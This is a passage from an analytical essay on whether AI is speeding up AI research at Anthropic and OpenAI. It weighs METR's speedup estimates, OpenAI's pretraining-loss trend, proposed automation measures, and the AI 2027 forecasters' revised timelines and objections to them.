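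A single unusually good model can also look like acceleration. Suppose a lab usually gains 15 points a year, then builds one model that adds another 6. That year's gain of 21 points is 1.4 times the usual rate, even if the next year's gain is 15 again. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, because they continue the faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's data with a jump at Mythos and still found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one.

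The choice of baseline can bias the result in either direction. METR notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. But AI was already helping researchers somewhat in that period, so comparing against it understates the gain over having no AI.

The table shows how much these disputes matter. It combines two of METR's figures for the change of pace with METR's 80% and the 44% from the example above, on the assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

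| Pace against the old trend | AI's share | Overall pace due to AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 80% | 1.74x | 2.1x |
| 2x | 44% | 1.36x | 1.5x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.31x | 1.5x |
| 1.4x | 44% | 1.16x | 1.2x |

A reader who fully accepts nostalgebraist's explanation would estimate AI's share to be even lower. The public evidence is consistent with every row of the table, and preferring the top row mostly means trusting METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

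### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which contains the company's own record of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki wanted developers to have a common measure on which to build shared safety standards.

The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the piece that comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces.

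*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, that means perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

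The change is more striking than it looks because, under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of computing power lowers loss by less than the one before. But the figures don't show what caused the change, and OpenAI's history suggests a cause other than AI.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The loss began to fall faster at almost exactly that time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks any alternative should have to improve on it.

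Suppose a lab's researchers make steady progress for two and a half years, but the lab can't build a better large model for the first two. It then puts everything they have learned into new models over the last six months. Its loss stays flat for two years and then falls five times as fast as it would have if each advance had gone into a model straight away, even though the research never sped up. AI could still have helped OpenAI fix its problems or scale up afterwards, but the loss curve would look much the same if it hadn't.

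Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining losses would therefore show little of the 2024 acceleration that nostalgebraist describes.

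In 2026 the two kinds of measure disagreed in the opposite direction. Loss broke sharply from its trend, but the Epoch index did not. Neither did MCI, the index in METR's study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a Swedish news article, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR researchers have suggested that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use a long output. Loss tests one prediction at a time, while most benchmarks let a model write at length before it answers. A model could therefore get much better at single predictions without improving as much at using a long answer. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold change can't be converted into a change in OpenAI's overall pace, let alone a progress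 multiplier.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and several objections to using loss as a limit on how far labs may go. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, he argues, so a limit on it would give labs an incentive to get more of their gains from that stage. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

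The omission of reinforcement learning is the only objection that is a serious problem for using OpenAI's figures to measure past progress. The others concern how labs would behave under a limit, and OpenAI trained these models without one. The choice of test material may also matter, because a model that had learned from more code, or from code in OpenAI's style, would predict the company's code better without being equally better at everything else.

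Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods, perhaps as early as 2027. He therefore probably doesn't think such a burst already caused the change of February 2026, though AI could still have played a smaller part in it.

### Measures that would separate the causes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Many concern oversight, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and whether people catch its mistakes. Several others relate directly to why a lab has sped up.

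| Measure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| How the lab divides its computing power | Whether experiments got more chips, as Tadepalli supposes |
| Number of researchers | How much hiring contributed |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital | Whether computing power is replacing people |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over and what people do instead |
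| Randomized trials comparing people and AI | How well AI does research tasks under controlled conditions |
| Staff surveys | Where people think AI helps, with the usual biases |

Computing power and headcount are the most useful measures for the dispute over METR's 80%, and Chan and colleagues consider both relatively easy for a company to track. With several years of data on both, an analyst could estimate how fast the lab would have improved if its researchers had gained nothing from AI. The gap between that estimate and the actual pace would be an upper limit on AI's direct contribution, as long as the weights on labour and computing power were about right. In 2026, midway through METR's investigation, Anthropic made this harder by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

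AI's contribution would still be mixed with that of new methods invented by people. If people invented a better form of reinforcement learning without AI's help, the pace would rise while chips and headcount stayed on trend, and the analyst would wrongly credit AI. Separating the two requires tracing individual advances to their sources. Researchers have tried this on a small public example, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One of METR's *Notes*, from April 2026, sorts contributions to the contest by whether people or AI agents made them. A lab could sort its own training improvements the same way, though many would have come from a person and an AI working together.

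Labs are reluctant to publish any of this because it could help their rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures to governments in confidence, and that governments might then publish industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they would make it harder to compare a lab that sped up in 2024 with one that sped up a year later, and nostalgebraist's argument depends on that comparison.

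## How the forecasters scored and revised their own assumptions

The forecasters behind AI 2027 moved their dates later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. The table gives two of their median dates for the automated coder milestone, the point at which a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
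| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group's November 2026 update considered a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which a lab would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Everyone who wrote it expected that milestone to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Measured speedups had little influence on these revisions until August 2026.

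### Why the dates first moved later

With Lifland's median inputs, one of the models behind AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Project's new model, from December 2025, predicted one in December 2031. The difference shrinks to a little over three years if the old model assumes that the length of tasks AI can do grows exponentially at a steady rate, instead of at a rate that keeps rising.

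About two of the five years came from assuming AI has a smaller effect on research before it can fully automate coding. Adding computing power for experiments, projecting slower growth in a lab's chips and staff, and updating other inputs each added roughly one year.

The two-year change had two causes. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so a lab that got a permanent 2x boost from AI would improve its algorithms twice as fast forever, even as the easy ideas ran out. The old model also overestimated AI speedups between 2025 and the arrival of the superhuman coder. About half of that excess came from the bug that titotal's critique exposed, and the rest came from the choice of a curve with higher early speedups than the new model has.

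The forecasters wrote that these improvements to the model changed their views more than any new evidence had. Kokotajlo wanted better evidence, and thought that a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months would give a much better trend to extrapolate than the one the group was using, METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability.

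The time horizon also accounted for most of the next revision. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both changes concern what AI can do on its own and don't depend on how much it speeds up a lab.

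### How the forecasters graded the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and concluded in February that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 50%, changes would take twice as long as in the scenario. One of the numbers they compared was OpenAI's valuation, which rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion by October. In the scenario, a company reached $500 billion in June, two months after the start instead of six, so reality moved about a third as fast on this measure.

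Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and most kinds of computing power grew roughly on schedule. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%.

Combining the predictions by category gave an overall score of 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse guide. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04x the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66x the pace of the forecasters' originally published curve, which contained an error.

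AI's effect on research scored far lower. Second Thoughts reports that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift had reached 17% of what they had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their new figure for the end of the year was close to what AI 2027 had assumed at the start.

A pace score works poorly when the real multiplier starts below the scenario's. Suppose the true progress multiplier rose from 1.03x in April 2025 to 1.13x in December. The gain from AI would have more than quadrupled in eight months, from 3% to 13%, but the multiplier would only just have reached the scenario's starting point, so its pace score would be zero. The score also compares two guesses, because the forecasters estimated both the scenario's uplift and the real one.

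Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which have little direct connection with what AI can do in practice. One of the forecasters replied that the labs' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's projections. Revenue is better evidence that people find AI useful than a benchmark score is, but a lab can sell a lot of coding agents without its own research going much faster.

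By August the score had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures Lifland and colleagues included and how they combined them. They had also dropped some old predictions, which could explain part of the rise, since SWE-bench had fallen well short of the dropped predictions for mid-2025. But they also dropped predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule. Uplift still lagged far behind, partly because of the lower starting estimate, and the forecasters conceded that "pace" was not a natural way to describe uplift.

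The forecasters turn a score into a date by dividing the scenario's elapsed time by the pace. Full coding automation at the start of 2027 would come 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace it would take 28 months, until the summer of 2027, and at 65% it would take 32 months, until the end of that year. The calculation assumes that one pace applies to everything, including the uplift that scored 17%.

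An outside check gave a result close to the higher scores. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an online post from autumn 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and called this a delay of weeks. The scenario was five months old in August, so events that took six months instead happened at about 83% of the predicted pace. These were the easiest predictions to verify, according to the post.

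### The August extrapolation

In August 2026 the group began using uplift itself to forecast the automated coder. The simplest version assumes that coding uplift minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t / d)

Here u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for u, 5 months for d, and an uplift of 20x at the automated coder milestone. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives Lifland and colleagues' date of May 2028.

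| Coding uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 53 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |

The middle column covers most of the disputed range for how much AI speeds up programmers today, from 1.2x in METR's second trial to 4x in Anthropic's Mythos poll. The highest gain (300%) is fifteen times the lowest (20%), but the corresponding dates are only 20 months apart. If the estimate of today's gain is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time.

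Precision matters more when uplift is close to 1x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower of METR's two results, as something like a lower bound, and starting there takes about 44 months. Starting at 1.2x instead, a difference that looks trivial to a programmer, changes the forecast by a year. A result below 1x, which METR's intervals allow, gives no date.

The doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it is the more valuable thing to measure, and measuring it takes at least two studies. Suppose the true gain doubles from 0.5 to 1 in five months. If the first study's estimate is 20% too low and the second's is 20% too high, the automated coder appears to be 13 months away. If the errors are reversed, it appears to be 55 months away. If the studies are instead fifteen months apart, the same errors give a range of 17 to 28 months. Two moderately accurate studies far apart would therefore help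 the forecast more than one excellent study, provided they measured the same thing in the same way.

The forecasters started from Anthropic's staff polls, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That implies that the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

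Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months looks reasonable if the series starts instead with Anthropic's larger survey of August 2025, which gave a speedup of 1.5x. The gain then grows sixfold in eight months. The same allowance for Mythos stretches that to about thirteen months, which makes the doubling time 5 months. The year-long rise in METR's survey implies a doubling time of about 7 months, which would move the May 2028 date to the start of 2029.

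Even if the bias in the staff polls stays constant, as Lifland and colleagues assume, the extrapolation also depends on the shape of the growth curve. They call steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many measures in AI, and expect growth to become faster than exponential as AI approaches full automation. There is little evidence for that default here, because two polls are too few to determine the shape of a curve.

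A reader also questioned the 20x threshold, arguing that AI may speed up human programmers by any amount and still produce nothing without them, so a lab's willingness to dismiss them depends on whether AI can work alone. The group's full model tries to account for this by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do and letting it reach 100%. The simple version assumes that AI can work alone at about 20x. Raising the threshold to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months, so the threshold matters less than the doubling time unless speedup and the ability to work alone are unrelated.

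The group also made forecasts from revenue and from METR's time horizon, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. The forecasters admit that they may still have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting the uplift inputs. The agreement is also weaker evidence because the same few people estimated the inputs to all three methods.

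### Was Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario?

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-caused speedup of 1.7x from METR's report and judged it to be five months ahead of AI 2027.

Their 1.7x is a change in the overall pace of progress, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with OpenBrain's progress multiplier. The converted figure is between 2.05x and 2.4x, depending on how much of progress comes from algorithms. OpenBrain passes through that range in January 2027, so Anthropic was about two months ahead in November 2026, or three months ahead counting from METR's last data in October. Comparing the unconverted 1.7x, which OpenBrain's multiplier passes around the summer of 2026, would wrongly put Anthropic behind.

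Comparing overall pace is the right approach, but the scenario's published figures don't support a five-month lead. Five months after November is April 2027, when OpenBrain already has a multiplier of at least 4x and, with the even split, an overall pace of 2.5x. The lead would be five months only if a 4x multiplier raised the overall pace to just 1.7x or so. Strong diminishing returns might justify that lower figure, but the models behind AI 2027 did not include them in this way.

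Whether Anthropic was ahead at all depends on how much acceleration one accepts and how much of it one attributes to AI. The table repeats the comparison for several estimates from the dispute over METR's findings, including dprkay's 1.63x. The calculations assume the even split and a steady growth in the gain from AI between the scenario's dates.

| Pace against the old trend | AI's share | Overall pace due to AI | When OpenBrain reaches it | Anthropic in November 2026 |
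|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 80% | 1.74x | January 2027 | 2 months ahead |
| 1.63x | 80% | 1.48x | December 2026 | 1 month ahead |
| 2x | 44% | 1.36x | August 2026 | 3 months behind |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.31x | Late spring 2026 | About half a year behind |
| 1.4x | 44% | 1.16x | Autumn 2025 | A year behind |

The forecasters' own figures suggest any lead was recent. In some simulations, they assume AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.2x in May 2026, slightly below the 1.25x that the scenario implies for early that year. Anthropic would then have gone from several months behind to a couple of months ahead in half a year, which helps explain why the update was so large.

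### From a faster lab to a forecast for 2027

In his August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, Kokotajlo had given a speedup of 1.7x by November 2026 a less than 4% chance. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
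| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from discarding simulations that don't match METR's estimate. This is a standard way to update a model, but very few simulations remain, and they come from the extremes of what the forecasters had thought plausible. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. Requiring simulations to also match the 1.2x figure for May moves the predictions later.

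The methods also share much of their evidence. They rely heavily on Anthropic's models, staff reports and automation data, so an error in how Anthropic measures itself could affect several rows at once. METR warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Lifland and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on METR being right. They acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They investigated why their old model had missed the speedup but reached no firm answer.

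### What outside forecasters expected

In August 2025, before any of these revisions, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people outside the group how likely a much larger acceleration was. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports the answers of eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions.

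The question concerned effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a lab uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would require sustaining three times the overall 2018–2024 pace for two years, which is a stricter test than briefly reaching 3x.

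The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought rapid acceleration was most likely to come from improvements made after a model's initial training and least likely from faster growth in physical computing power. If AI came to outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians would rise to 20.5% and 18%. AI beating people at the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would have given them little new information, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

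METR's later estimate of a 2x pace at Anthropic doesn't settle that forecast, because a lab could still average 3x by going at 2x in 2027 and 4x in 2028. AI 2027 implies an overall pace of 2.5x in March 2027 and much more by the end of the year, so its authors expected something both groups considered unlikely. The pilot had only 18 participants, who disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so it is better evidence of disagreement among informed people than of the right odds.

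### Independent responses to the November update

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome, and thought much of the update should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying they were speeding up.

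The most detailed objection came from Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown to twice its trend level, this alone would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.24, according to Greenblatt's rule of thumb. The case for extrapolating AI's contribution is weaker if that contribution was smaller.

Tadepalli also tested whether the large uplifts that would explain the acceleration are plausible, by asking what a lab should be willing to give up for them. Under the square-root rule for staff, making everyone 7 times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. If its best AI provides that speedup, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the AI. Under Greenblatt's weights, it should also prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's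 researchers would agree.

OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3x, which would multiply the overall pace by only 1.10 to 1.12. However, GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model, and the 1.3x excludes its own uplift over having no AI. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, but not dramatically. The method is still better than asking for a multiple, because people have to weigh AI against something whose value they know.

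Tadepalli's remaining evidence is less direct. Although Google DeepMind's internal models were supposedly weaker, its public models caught up with the leaders in autumn 2026. This suggests that having the best AI for research was not decisive. But a company can also catch up through more chips or better ideas, and Tadepalli accepts that an internal gap probably remains. Tadepalli also addresses the group's 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR studied progress in AI research, so its estimate provides little evidence about whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else, where useful training data may be harder to collect.

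Davidson found METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. Davidson thinks a doubling of pace through extra labour rules out the strictest claims that computing power limits research, but not a limit that takes effect later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role still have to explain the faster progress. If it didn't come from more research labour, Davidson argues, each unit of research effort must be achieving more than they thought, which would also strengthen the feedback loop from better AI to faster research. This argument omits the possibility, raised by Tadepalli, that extra chips for experiments made progress faster, which wouldn't strengthen that loop.
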